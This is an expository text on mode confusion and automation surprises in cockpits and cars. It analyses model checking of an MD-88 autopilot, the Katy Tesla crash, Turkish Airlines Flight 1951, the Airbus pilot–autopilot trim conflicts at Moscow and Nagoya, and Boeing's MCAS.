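The two models start as the pair (L1, Low). After two automatic shifts they reach (L3, Low), which still match because L3 is a low gear. Then the driver pushes the lever up. The machine goes to High but the driver's model goes to Medium, and this mismatch is an error state.

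The display correctly showed Low just before the driver pushed the lever. Looking at it more carefully would not have helped, because the driver knew the current gear but could not predict what the lever would do without knowing whether the transmission was in L3. A light that flashed at every automatic shift would not have been enough either, because the driver would have had to count the flashes.

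Under Degani and Heymann's rule, a display can safely combine two internal states under one label if they belong to the same mode, allow the same operator actions, and continue to meet both conditions after any identical sequence of events. L2 and L3 cannot share a label because the same push of the lever leads to different gears. For a machine with 18 states and 42 transitions, their method produced an operator's model with six states and 12 transitions that was still correct for the task. A simple model can therefore be correct if it leaves out only differences that never affect the operator's task.

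### The MD-88 altitude capture

People can check a small transmission by hand, but they easily miss sequences in larger systems. Model checking automates the search. A program starts from the initial state, tries every possible event there and in each resulting state, and reports any sequence that breaks a stated condition. The program stops when it finds no new states.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applied this technique to an incident from a NASA study of 22 airline crews flying two-hour simulator missions. A crew in an MD-88, a twin-engined airliner, had levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set the new altitude, which armed altitude capture, the function that makes the aircraft level off there.

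At 4,000 feet the captain switched to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot began levelling off, as it should, and disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This cancelled the levelling-off, and with capture disarmed the autopilot would not stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, before intervening to level the aircraft at about 5,500 feet.

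The captain's explanation was wrong, because capture had armed and later disarmed itself. The only sign that it had disarmed was that the annunciator's window for armed modes went blank. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, describes a similar autopilot in which turning the vertical speed wheel normally sets how fast the aircraft approaches its target altitude. Once the aircraft is capturing that altitude, the same movement makes it fly away from the target. The annunciator can show the same label for a climb that will stop at the assigned altitude and for one that will not.

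Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables, its mode (vertical speed, constant airspeed, altitude capture or altitude hold) and whether capture was armed. Six events could change them. The pilot could select any of three modes or press the capture button, and the aircraft could near or reach the selected altitude. Rushby left out the actual altitudes and speeds.

The pilot's model had one variable, whether capture was on. In this model, capture stays on from when the pilot arms it until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. Rushby counted the models as agreeing if the pilot believes capture is on exactly when the real system has it armed or is already in altitude capture mode. The search took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that broke this condition.

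| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | vertical speed | no | no | no |
| Pilot arms capture | vertical speed | yes | yes | yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | altitude capture | no | yes | yes |
| Pilot adjusts vertical speed | vertical speed | no | no | yes |

The mode changes as the aircraft nears the altitude, but the pilot's prediction becomes wrong only when the pilot acts, as happened at Bangalore.

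The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson and NASA's Everett Palmer had already found this problem by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached the selected altitude and went into altitude hold. When Rushby added this repair to the model, the search found a new mismatch. If the pilot selected altitude hold during the climb, the repaired autopilot disarmed capture, but capture stayed armed in the pilot's model. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other design goals, but they had not reported this effect.

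Rushby changed the repair so that altitude hold would suspend capture without disarming it. The search then found that if a pilot pressed the capture button again after the aircraft had begun levelling off, the pilot would believe that capture was cancelled, but the aircraft would continue levelling off. Rushby therefore made the button inactive during that phase. The next search covered all seven reachable states of the combined models and found no mismatch.

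That result holds only if the pilot knows the button is inactive. Rushby switched it off in both models, so the simulated pilot never expects a press to work during that phase. A real pilot who expected it to work would be in one of Degani and Heymann's augmenting states. Rushby called the best solution "not obvious" and chose this one for simplicity.

To represent a forgetful pilot, Rushby added an event that reversed the pilot's belief about capture at random moments, and a light that showed whether capture was armed. As long as the pilot checked the light before every action, the search found no action that led to a surprise. But on the original MD-88 design, a light would have been little help to the captain, who turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode changed. Rushby's model records the order of events but not the time between them.

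### What the search depends on

A search can only compare the machine with the mental model that the analyst gives it. Rushby did not claim to know what any particular pilot believed, and argued that a plausible model is enough to find error-prone designs. This is reasonable, but a search that finds no problems does not rule them out for pilots with other beliefs. Rushby also did not know whether the simplified autopilot matched the real one, and presented the work as a demonstration of the method.

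Researchers can test how plausible a mental model is by asking pilots to explain an aircraft's behaviour. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 89 airline pilots why an aircraft failed to level off after its pilot selected a lower altitude during the capture phase. Forty-four gave only sound explanations, 37 gave no sound ones, and eight gave a mixture of sound and unsound ones. Flying experience did not predict who did well across the questionnaire's scenarios.

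These pilots knew that something odd had happened and had time to think about it, so predicting it in flight would probably be harder. Their answers suggest that the model Rushby assumed, which lacks the capture phase, is realistic for many pilots but too simple for many others. By contrast, 83% of pilots gave only sound explanations when the aircraft flew through a runway's radio beam after a sharp turn. Mauro and colleagues point out that this can also happen when flying by hand, whereas hand flying has no equivalent of the capture phase. The altitude at which capture begins also varies from flight to flight, so pilots can't memorise it.

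The number of states is a separate problem. Rushby's autopilot variables have 4 × 2 = 8 combinations, or 16 with the pilot's belief included. Each further yes-or-no variable doubles the total, and 25 such variables alone give more than 33 million states. Sherry and colleagues describe an autopilot's behaviour by five outputs, such as its altitude target and how it controls thrust. The values they list give 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations, although the autopilot does not allow all of them. This count leaves out the inputs that determine which combination applies.

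In 2002 Rushby considered searches through tens of millions of states routine, and other techniques could handle many more. But a quantity such as altitude can take so many values that analysts usually have to simplify it. Rushby, for example, recorded only whether the aircraft was near the selected altitude. Simplifying may leave out a detail that matters. It can also produce false alarms, because the program may explore physically impossible sequences, such as the aircraft arriving at an altitude before coming near it. Analysts can remove a false alarm by adding detail to the model, but this increases the number of states.

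Rushby also noted that the method does not cover demands on the operator's attention or difficulty in recalling the right mental model. A list of possible sequences also does not show which ones are likely. In *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, Bolton, Zheng and Kang propose adding probabilities of human error to such analyses. The list is still useful to designers without probabilities, because a computer can find in a fraction of a second a sequence that test pilots may never happen to fly.

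### The crash in Katy, Texas

After an accident, investigators can often recover the machine's states from recorded data, but they have no such record of the operator's understanding of the machine. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that can steer, change lanes and obey traffic signals but requires the driver's full attention.

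*Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a driver whose Tesla hit a house in a fatal crash in Texas told police that the self-driving software was on. In July, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published preliminary findings. Data from the car showed that the driver had engaged the software and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Shepardson, 2026, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*). The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

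The driver's statement may be consistent with the data, because the system had been on and the driver may not have known that pressing the accelerator overrode it. If the driver pressed the accelerator believing that the system would still control the speed, this was a mode error. But the driver may have meant to press the brake, a slip that could also happen in a car with no automation. Or the driver may have known exactly what the accelerator would do. The preliminary findings fit all three explanations.

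The findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's action, not the software, caused the car to accelerate, but they do not establish what the driver believed. To show mode confusion, investigators would need evidence of what the driver expected when pressing the pedal, which a statement to police that the system was on does not provide.

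## How one surprise leads to the next

When a pilot's correction of a mode error goes wrong, the pilot has a second problem to understand and less time to solve it.

### The steps of a cascade

A cascade starts with a mismatch that nobody has noticed. The system may have changed mode by itself, the operator may have made a wrong entry, or a sensor may be supplying false data. At first the aircraft can look normal. Until it reaches its assigned altitude, an aircraft that will level off there climbs the same way as one that will fly through it.

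Operators usually notice the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour. The mode display changes as soon as the mode does, but the flight path may not look wrong for another minute.

The operator then chooses a correction that would work if their faulty mental model were right. It may still work if it has the same effect in the system's actual mode as in the mode the operator assumes. Otherwise it may do nothing or make the problem worse.

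The system responds to the operator's correction according to the mode it is actually in. It may undo the correction to restore its own target, or it may change mode again, as the MD-88's autopilot did when the captain turned the vertical speed wheel. The operator now has two unexplained events and can't easily tell which effects come from the original fault and which from the correction. Meanwhile the aircraft keeps moving, so there is less time for the next attempt.

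Operators can break the sequence by switching to a simpler form of control, but they often persist with the automation. Woods and Sarter heard of pilots who spent too long trying to make one mode work. A pilot asked why they hadn't turned the automation off might reply, "I tried to get it to do what I had programmed it to do." Someone involved in training told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing to learn was "when to click it off".

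### Accidents that "go sour"

In what Woods and Sarter call a "going sour" accident, a seemingly minor event that the crew could recover from turns into an emergency through a series of wrong actions, omissions and misunderstandings between people and automation. The idea came from research on incidents in operating theatres. In aviation, crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground are called controlled flight into terrain. Woods and Sarter suggest that some of these are really "managed flight into terrain", because the automation was flying and the crew was supervising it.

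Their test for such an accident is whether reviewers say afterwards that all the necessary data was available and ask why nobody put it together. The test is loose because people who know the outcome tend to find the clues obvious, and could say the same of many accidents that involved no automation. It is more useful as a warning to investigators that the data may have been available but not observable.

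Small events grow partly because of what Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle. The more trouble there is in the aircraft or plant, or the faster events unfold, the more information people have to process. They also have to monitor more, switch their attention more often and communicate more, including with the automation. Any extra work needed to understand or direct the automation therefore tends to come when they are busiest.

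A crew in cruise can spend a minute typing a new route into the flight management computer without much risk. If air traffic control changes the runway shortly before landing, the same minute of typing takes a pilot's attention away from speed and height. Wiener called this kind of automation "clumsy" because it saves work when crews have little to do and adds work when they already have too much.

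According to the escalation principle, a cascade becomes harder to stop with each round because the crew has to diagnose a more confusing situation while handling more of their other work. Woods and Sarter based the principle on field studies and presented it as a general relationship, but they did not measure how steeply the demands rise.

### Silent compensation

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 held the aircraft level as one engine lost power, and the one on the leaking three-engined jet did the same as a wing grew lighter. Woods and Sarter say that automation can also silently compensate for ice on the wings.

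The operator gets so little warning because the autopilot keeps the aircraft on course until it can no longer correct for the fault. Suppose a fault pushes the aircraft off course with a force that grows at a steady rate *r*, and the autopilot can apply a correcting force of at most *L*. The autopilot can cancel the disturbance completely until time *L*/*r*. If the force grows by one unit a minute and the limit is ten units, the aircraft will stay on course for ten minutes and then start to drift.

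An operator who watches only the course will see nothing wrong during those ten minutes. The sign of trouble is how much correction the autopilot is applying, which few operators have reason to check. If the autopilot then disconnects, the operator must suddenly supply all ten units of correction by hand, without having felt the force build up. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control. The operator may take over too late, or take over unprepared and lose control of the aircraft for a time.

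### A time budget

Whether an operator recovers depends on how long each step takes compared with the time available:

margin = time to harm − (detection + diagnosis + action + response)

Time to harm runs from the start of the mismatch to the point where recovery is no longer possible. Detection is the time until the operator notices the mismatch, diagnosis is the time spent working out what to do, and action is the time needed to do it. Response is the time the aircraft or plant takes to react. The margin is the time to harm minus these four times, and if it is positive, the operator recovers in time.

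This example uses invented numbers. An aircraft is 3,000 feet above the lowest safe altitude when an unnoticed mode change makes it descend at 1,500 feet per minute. At that rate, it will reach the lowest safe altitude in 120 seconds. The crew takes 40 seconds to notice, 15 to diagnose the problem and five to act. If the correction is right, the aircraft stops descending ten seconds later, leaving a margin of 50 seconds.

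Now suppose the correction is wrong for the active mode and immediately doubles the rate of descent. The crew makes it after 60 seconds, when the aircraft has 1,500 feet left. At 3,000 feet per minute, the aircraft will descend that far in 30 seconds. The crew notices and diagnoses the new problem faster than the first, but still runs out of time.

| | Correct first correction | Mistaken first correction |
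|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | 120 s | 60 + 30 = 90 s |
| Detection | 40 s | 40 + 10 = 50 s |
| Diagnosis | 15 s | 15 + 10 = 25 s |
| Action | 5 s | 5 + 5 = 10 s |
| Response | 10 s | 10 s |
| Margin | 50 s | −5 s |

The mistake reduced the margin by 55 seconds because harm came 30 seconds sooner and the crew spent 25 seconds repeating the steps.

The crew could have done better by disconnecting the automation and levelling off by hand once they noticed the descent, without diagnosing the problem. That would have taken 40 + 5 + 10 = 55 seconds, leaving a margin of 65 seconds. This supports Airbus's advice to revert to simpler control first. The advice works only if the same action is safe whatever the cause and the operator has actually disconnected the system causing the trouble.

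### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 flying from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The first officer was flying under the supervision of the captain, who was also the instructor. A safety pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

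The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing the reflection of a radio signal. The left one gave a false reading of −8 feet. The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, which was working, but the autothrottle used the left one. The autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter only if the left one had registered a fault, which it had not.

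The autothrottle's retard flare mode moves the thrust levers to idle just before touchdown. It engages when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended far enough, and the aircraft is not holding or heading for a selected altitude. The false reading met the height condition while the aircraft was still holding 2,000 feet. When the crew selected a descent, the aircraft stopped holding that altitude. This met the last condition, and the autothrottle moved the levers to idle.

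The times, heights and speeds below come from the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). The glide path is the radio beam that marks the correct angle of descent.

| Time | Height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 ft | 175 knots | The aircraft lines up with the runway, above the glide path |
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft | 168 knots | The crew selects a descent; "RETARD" appears and the thrust levers go to idle |
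| 10:24:36 | | | The safety pilot mentions a radio altimeter failure; the captain acknowledges it |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 ft | 169 knots | The aircraft meets the glide path |
| 10:25:10 | 900 ft | 158 knots | The crew extends the flaps for landing, then selects 144 knots |
| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | 144 knots | The speed falls below the selected value |
| 10:25:37 | 500 ft | about 125 knots | The captain calls out the height during the landing checklist |
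| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | just under 110 knots | The stick shaker vibrates the control columns to warn of a stall |
| 10:25:49 | | 107 knots | The captain takes control; the autothrottle returns the levers to idle |
| 10:25:50 | | | One of the pilots disconnects the autothrottle |
| 10:25:56 | about 350 ft | | The levers go fully forward |
| 10:26:03 | Ground | | The recording ends |

All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for a surprise were present. Nobody had commanded the thrust reduction. The pilots' manuals did not explain that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying. The only display of the autothrottle's mode was the word "RETARD" among the other mode labels.

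The approach also made the mistake harder to notice. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in close to the runway at 2,000 feet, so it reached the runway's centreline about 170 feet above the glide path. The crew had to lose height and speed together, and idle thrust is normal for that. The Dutch Safety Board calculated that for about the first 75 seconds after the aircraft left 2,000 feet, its behaviour was consistent with the crew's commands to the automation. After that, the pilots had to notice that the thrust had not increased, and the Board considered the absence of a change very hard to detect.

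From then on the autopilot silently compensated for the missing thrust by raising the nose to stay on the glide path as the aircraft slowed. The nose rose from about five degrees to ten in the last 15 seconds before the stick shaker activated. A pilot who checked only the flight path would have found it correct. The displays showed the falling speed and rising nose, and the box around the speed turned amber and flashed nine seconds before the stick shaker. But the pilots were working through the landing checklist, and the captain had just asked the safety pilot to tell the cabin crew to sit down.

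When the stick shaker started, someone, probably the first officer, pushed the thrust levers more than halfway forward within a second. This would have been right in the mode the crew expected, where the levers stay where the pilot puts them. But in retard flare mode, the autothrottle pulls them back as soon as the pilot stops pushing. The captain called "I have" to take control, and the first officer presumably let go. The autothrottle returned the levers to idle in about a second. The abandoned take-off at 40 knots in Sarter and Woods's experiment posed the same problem, with the levers moving in the opposite direction.

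One of the pilots then disconnected the autothrottle, but the thrust levers stayed at idle for several more seconds. They went fully forward nine seconds after the stick shaker began. In simulator tests, pilots could recover with normal techniques if they acted within about five seconds, so the crew was about four seconds too late, measured from the stick shaker.

The five-second limit depended on what else the pilots did. In further simulations, the aircraft survived a nine-second delay if the pilot disconnected the autopilot immediately and kept the nose low enough to avoid a stall. It lost about 450 feet, almost all the height available. The accident crew let the aircraft stall. Recovering from the stall would have taken 500 to 800 feet, and the aircraft had only 400 to 450.

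The autopilot's silent compensation also made the recovery harder. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot had trimmed the tailplane fully nose-up. Full thrust from engines under the wings also raises the nose, so pilots in the simulator sometimes had to push the control column fully forward to prevent a stall.

Detecting the problem took by far the most time. The levers had gone to idle roughly 90 seconds before the stick shaker went off, and the pilots gave no sign of noticing the falling speed until then. They could also have escaped at 1,000 feet without understanding the problem. Turkish Airlines required a crew to abandon the landing if the aircraft was not fully prepared for it at that height. The landing checklist was unfinished and the flaps were not in their final position, but the crew continued. Pressing the go-around button would have ended the retard flare mode and increased the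 thrust, whatever the pilots believed about the altimeter.

The accident is better evidence for late detection and silent compensation than for a long chain of surprising reactions between crew and machine. The autothrottle undid one correction, and the change of control between the two pilots probably contributed. The recorders show the positions of the levers but not who was holding them.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

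The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce accidents like this however carefully people design and run them. His theory, which grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, depends on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling.

In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan for and operators can't readily see. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes components that serve several functions. When one fails, problems appear in several places and it is unclear which part caused them. Some interactions also form feedback loops that operators can't observe directly and may not know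 exist.

On Flight 1951, the false height reading affected much more than the autothrottle. Warnings about the landing gear sounded repeatedly during the descent. The crew's attempt to engage a second autopilot failed and disconnected the first. Steering guidance disappeared from the captain's display, and a warning light for the speed brakes came on beside the light showing that they were ready. All of this came from the left altimeter, but none of it indicated to the crew that the autothrottle might reduce thrust. The later 737 MAX accidents also began with a single faulty sensor.

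Tight coupling means there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so a failure in one immediately affects the other. The autothrottle acted on the left altimeter's reading without checking it against the right one. Boeing had software for some newer 737s that compared the two and blocked retard flare mode if they differed by more than 20 feet. This software was not compatible with the autothrottle on the accident aircraft, and the Dutch Safety Board found that it did not always prevent the problem even where it was installed. Perrow thought that safety devices could cause accidents because they add parts and interactions.

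Perrow may be right that accidents are inevitable, but this does not show that they will be frequent or that better design is pointless. If each flight has an independent probability *p* of a serious accident, the probability of at least one in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows for any *p* above zero. With an illustrative risk of one in a million, the chance of at least one accident in five million flights is more than 99%. With a risk ten times smaller, it is about 39%. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" point to complex, hazardous operations with very good safety records.

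Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applied Perrow's theory to weapons that would select and attack targets by themselves. Few such weapons existed at the time. Scharre argues that the risk depends heavily on how long a system can go on failing before a person corrects it, and distinguishes three kinds of control:

- A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for a person's approval.
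- A supervised system continues unless a person intervenes.
- A fully autonomous system continues without anyone being able to intervene in time.

The damage a system can do before someone corrects it depends on this delay and on how dangerous its task is. A faulty semi-autonomous weapon might attack one wrong target before its operator refuses to approve another. A fully autonomous one could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same flaw could do so at the same time. Scharre therefore recommends keeping a person in the loop as a fail-safe wherever possible.

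UNIDIR doubts that combining people and machines in this way would be enough, because greater autonomy can increase a person's workload and leave them struggling to understand the system when they need to intervene. Flight 1951 supports this doubt, since the three qualified pilots in the cockpit could have intervened at any time. But a semi-autonomous weapon waits for its operator, whereas an aircraft on approach keeps descending while the crew works out what is wrong. Scharre's fail-safe is weaker when the system cannot stop safely and a person has to catch a mistake as it happens. Scharre acknowledges that supervisors need time to recognise a failure and choose a response.

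Woods and Sarter explain why most sequences never become accidents. Operators develop procedures, warnings and personal tricks for dealing with awkward automation, and their expertise usually lets them stop a problem early. An accident also requires several unfavourable circumstances at once, such as fatigue, poor teamwork, an unusual situation or a late transfer of control.

Other crews faced much the same problem with the 737's altimeter and landed safely. The Dutch Safety Board describes six such flights, on which retard flare mode engaged too early. Two were on the accident aircraft in the two days before the accident. On the other four, which took place after the accident, the pilots took control of the thrust within ten seconds and the speed never fell more than four knots below its target.

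These crews had advantages that the crew of Flight 1951 lacked. On three of the six flights, both autopilots disconnected, which would have alerted the pilots. On a fourth, the first officer was flying by hand and felt the levers move. The later crews may also have known about the fault, because Boeing sent airlines a notice a week after the accident.

The earlier flight most like the accident was an approach to Damascus the previous day, with only the right autopilot engaged. Retard flare mode stayed active for 94 seconds, and the speed fell 16 knots below its target before the crew recovered. The pilots then switched the autothrottle back on, and the same thing happened ten seconds later. This time they disconnected the autothrottle within two seconds. They also had more time than the accident crew, because the mode first engaged at about 2,500 feet, when the aircraft was flying 54 knots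 faster than the selected speed.

Boeing had reviewed two similar events in 2004, using simulator tests and a statistical analysis. It concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to intervene and recover. Most crews did, but their success made the fault look less serious than it was. The fault had occurred on two earlier flights of the accident aircraft, but the pilots did not report it because it did not recur on the return flight and could not be reproduced on the ground. None of the 550 safety reports that Turkish Airlines received from cockpit crews in 2008 mentioned radio altimeter problems. The Board thought that more reports might have led Boeing to look again.

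## Accidents in which crew and automation worked against each other

On Flight 1951 the autothrottle undid the crew's correction once, and one of the pilots disconnected it about a second later. Such a conflict can last much longer when the pilot and the automation move different parts of the tail. For a while their inputs cancel out, and the aircraft can fly almost normally while both inputs grow.

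### Elevator and stabiliser

The horizontal part of an airliner's tail has two moving surfaces. The larger one, the stabiliser, can tilt slowly as a whole through several degrees. The elevator, a flap along the stabiliser's rear edge, moves immediately when a pilot pushes or pulls the control column.

Pilots use the elevator for quick changes in pitch. They then trim the aircraft, which means tilting the stabiliser until the nose stays where they want it without their having to hold the column forward or back. Pilots flying by hand usually trim with a thumb switch, while the autopilot trims by itself.

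One degree of stabiliser changes an aircraft's pitch more than one degree of elevator does. Suppose, for illustration, that it changes the pitch twice as much. If the stabiliser tilts seven degrees in the nose-up direction, the pilot then needs 14 degrees of nose-down elevator to cancel it. The elevator of an Airbus A310 moves down by less than 15 degrees, so the pilot would have almost none left to counter any further nose-up push. Added thrust gives such a push, as it did in the simulator tests after Flight 1951.

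### Interflug at Moscow, 1991

On 11 February 1991, an A310 of the German airline Interflug was approaching Moscow on autopilot with 109 people on board when air traffic control told the crew to abandon the landing. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), on a later crash in Japan, summarises the German investigators' findings.

The crew selected go-around mode, which adds thrust and climbs away from the runway. The aircraft was light and climbed steeply, so the pilot pushed the column forward to lower the nose. Airbus had designed the system so that a push of roughly 20 kilograms disconnected the autopilot's motor from the elevator, which let pilots overpower a faulty autopilot. But the autopilot could still trim the stabiliser. As the pilot pushed the nose below the climb attitude that go-around mode required, the autopilot tilted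 the stabiliser to raise the nose again. Eventually the elevator was 14 degrees nose-down and the stabiliser 12 degrees nose-up.

Then the aircraft approached its selected altitude, and the autopilot left go-around mode to level off. In the new mode, a firm push on the column switched the autopilot off. The pilot was still pushing, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the stabiliser where it was and the engines at high thrust. The crew believed it was still on.

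The nose rose to 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled at 4,327 feet, dropped to 1,487, and climbed again. It repeated this cycle, climbing higher each time, and reached 11,755 feet on the fourth climb. Nobody was hurt, and the crew regained control after reducing the thrust and unintentionally operating the electric trim, which moved the stabiliser back towards nose-down.

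### China Airlines Flight 140 at Nagoya, 1994

Three years later, the same conflict began much closer to the ground. On 26 April 1994, the first officer of an Airbus A300-600R was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever, a switch that selects go-around mode and sits below the knob of each thrust lever. The switch moves in the same direction as a pilot's fingers when pulling the thrust levers back, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought this design had contributed to the mistake.

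| Local time | Height | Stabiliser, nose-up | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | 1,070 ft | 5.3° | The first officer triggers the go lever; thrust rises |
| 20:14:12 | 1,040 ft | 5.3° | The captain tells him to "disengage it" |
| 20:14:18 | 1,040 ft | 5.3° | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which go into go-around mode |
| About 20:14:36 | | 12.3° | The stabiliser nears its limit while the first officer pushes the column |
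| About 20:14:48 | | 12.3° | The first officer disconnects the autopilots |
| 20:14:57 | About 550 ft | 12.3° | A stall-protection function starts to increase the thrust |
| 20:15:03 | About 500 ft | 12.3° | The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward |
| 20:15:11 | | 12.3° | The captain decides to go around and adds thrust; the aircraft climbs steeply |
| 20:15:31 | 1,730 ft | 7.4° | The aircraft, already stalled, starts to fall |
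| 20:15:45 | Ground | | The aircraft crashes, killing 264 of the 271 people on board |

The captain knew which mode was active and pointed it out to the first officer several times, but neither of them managed to disengage it. To disengage it, a pilot had to select both a new vertical mode and a new lateral mode. If the pilot selected only vertical speed, "GO AROUND" disappeared from the annunciator, but part of the function remained active. The aircraft's operating manual did not explain this.

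The first officer also seems to have tried to trim. The cockpit recorder picked up what was probably the sound of the thumb switch three times while the autopilots were on. The switch had no effect because an engaged autopilot blocks it.

After the autopilots disconnected, the switch would have worked. But the first officer reported, "Sir, I still cannot push it down," and for more than 20 seconds the stabiliser stayed where the autopilots had left it. Turning off the automation, usually the right response to a surprise, had ended the conflict but left the aircraft out of trim. The pilots also had to recognise this. The captain asked, "What's the matter with this?" as he pushed the column as far as it would go, and his remarks suggest that he never realised the aircraft was out of trim.

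The stall protection made things worse. It adds thrust when the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, becomes too large. The extra thrust normally helps an aircraft regain speed, but here it raised the nose further because the elevator had little power left to oppose it.

The commission could not establish who had engaged the autopilots or why. The pilots may have hoped that the autopilots, once in landing mode, would return the aircraft to the correct descent path. The captain may not have realised that the autopilots were on, or he may have thought, perhaps from flying the Boeing 747, that he could safely keep overriding them.

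A warning horn might have corrected him. In Airbus's original design, it sounded whenever the stabiliser kept moving, whether a pilot or the autopilot was trimming. The British regulator asked Airbus to stop the horn sounding excessively during automatic landings, and Airbus silenced it whenever the autopilot was in command. The crew could still have seen a striped trim wheel turning beside the thrust levers, but the cockpit was dark and they were watching the approach.

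### Why Moscow did not prevent Nagoya

Moscow was the third known incident of this kind. In an earlier one, in March 1985, the crew of an A300-600 pushed the column to keep descending while the autopilot was holding an altitude, apparently believing it was off. The stabiliser moved to its nose-up limit. Airbus then designed a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed or pulled the column with more than 15 kilograms of force. The French authorities approved the modification in March 1988, but it did not apply in go-around mode or in the last part of an automatic landing.

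The next two incidents, at Helsinki in January 1989 and Moscow in 1991, happened in go-around mode. At Helsinki, the captain of an older A300 triggered the go levers by accident, as the first officer later did at Nagoya, and pushed forward on the controls to resist the climb and spare the passengers discomfort. The nose rose to 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots before the crew recovered by trimming with the hand wheel.

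In June 1993, 28 months after the Moscow incident, Airbus extended the disconnect function to go-around mode above 400 feet. It classified the modification as "recommended", not "mandatory". China Airlines therefore decided to modify each flight control computer the next time it needed repair, but none needed repair before the crash. The commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots at Nagoya and prevented the abnormal trim.

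The knowledge gained at Moscow also did not reliably reach the two pilots. China Airlines used a technical report on the incident in training, but both men joined the A300-600R too late to attend. The first officer's instructor marked a demonstration of autopilot misuse during a go-around as completed, but nobody could establish what it had involved. The captain trained on another airline's simulator, using a checklist that did not include that demonstration. According to French and Taiwanese officials, that simulator could not reproduce the override.

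Airbus had warned pilots in the manual that working against the autopilot in these modes could be hazardous, but it had also described the override as a protection against a faulty autopilot. Pilots who suspected a fault could therefore read the manual as advice to push against the autopilot, and they had no reason to consult it otherwise.

China Airlines had received the recommendation to make the modification nine months before the accident. After the crash, the Taiwanese authorities ordered the airline to make it promptly, and the work was finished in about four months. FlightGlobal reported that the Japanese inquiry blamed both Airbus and the airline. The inquiry's findings suggest that the engineering work was easier than getting everyone to treat three non-fatal incidents as urgent.

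### MCAS and the single sensor

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the automation pushed the nose down while pilots tried to raise it. The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which made it more prone to pitch up at high angles of attack. To reduce that tendency and make the MAX handle like the earlier model, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trimmed the stabiliser nose-down.

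The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It took the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors, without comparing it with the other, and followed these rules:

- If the measured angle exceeded a threshold, MCAS trimmed nose-down, for up to about ten seconds.
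- If the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabiliser to its earlier position.
- If a pilot used the thumb switches, MCAS stopped.
- If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot finished trimming, MCAS trimmed nose-down again.

Lowering the nose would reduce the angle measured by a working sensor and end the sequence, but if the sensor was stuck at a high reading, no movement of the aircraft could end it.

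If MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down at *m* degrees per second for *t* seconds, and the pilot trims back at *p* degrees per second for *u* seconds, each cycle leaves the stabiliser *mt* − *pu* degrees further nose-down. The pilot can keep flying by reversing the whole movement every cycle, but falling half a degree short each time leaves the aircraft two and a half degrees out of trim after five cycles.

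Pulling the column back did not stop MCAS, although it stopped other unwanted nose-down trim. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that a switch under the cockpit floor cuts off the trim motor when a pilot moves the column against the direction of trim. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that switch whenever MCAS was active. A pilot who felt the nose going down could not tell whether pulling back would stop the trim without knowing which system was moving the stabiliser. Similarly, the driver in Heymann and Degani's example needed to know which hidden setting the transmission was in.

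### Lion Air Flight 610

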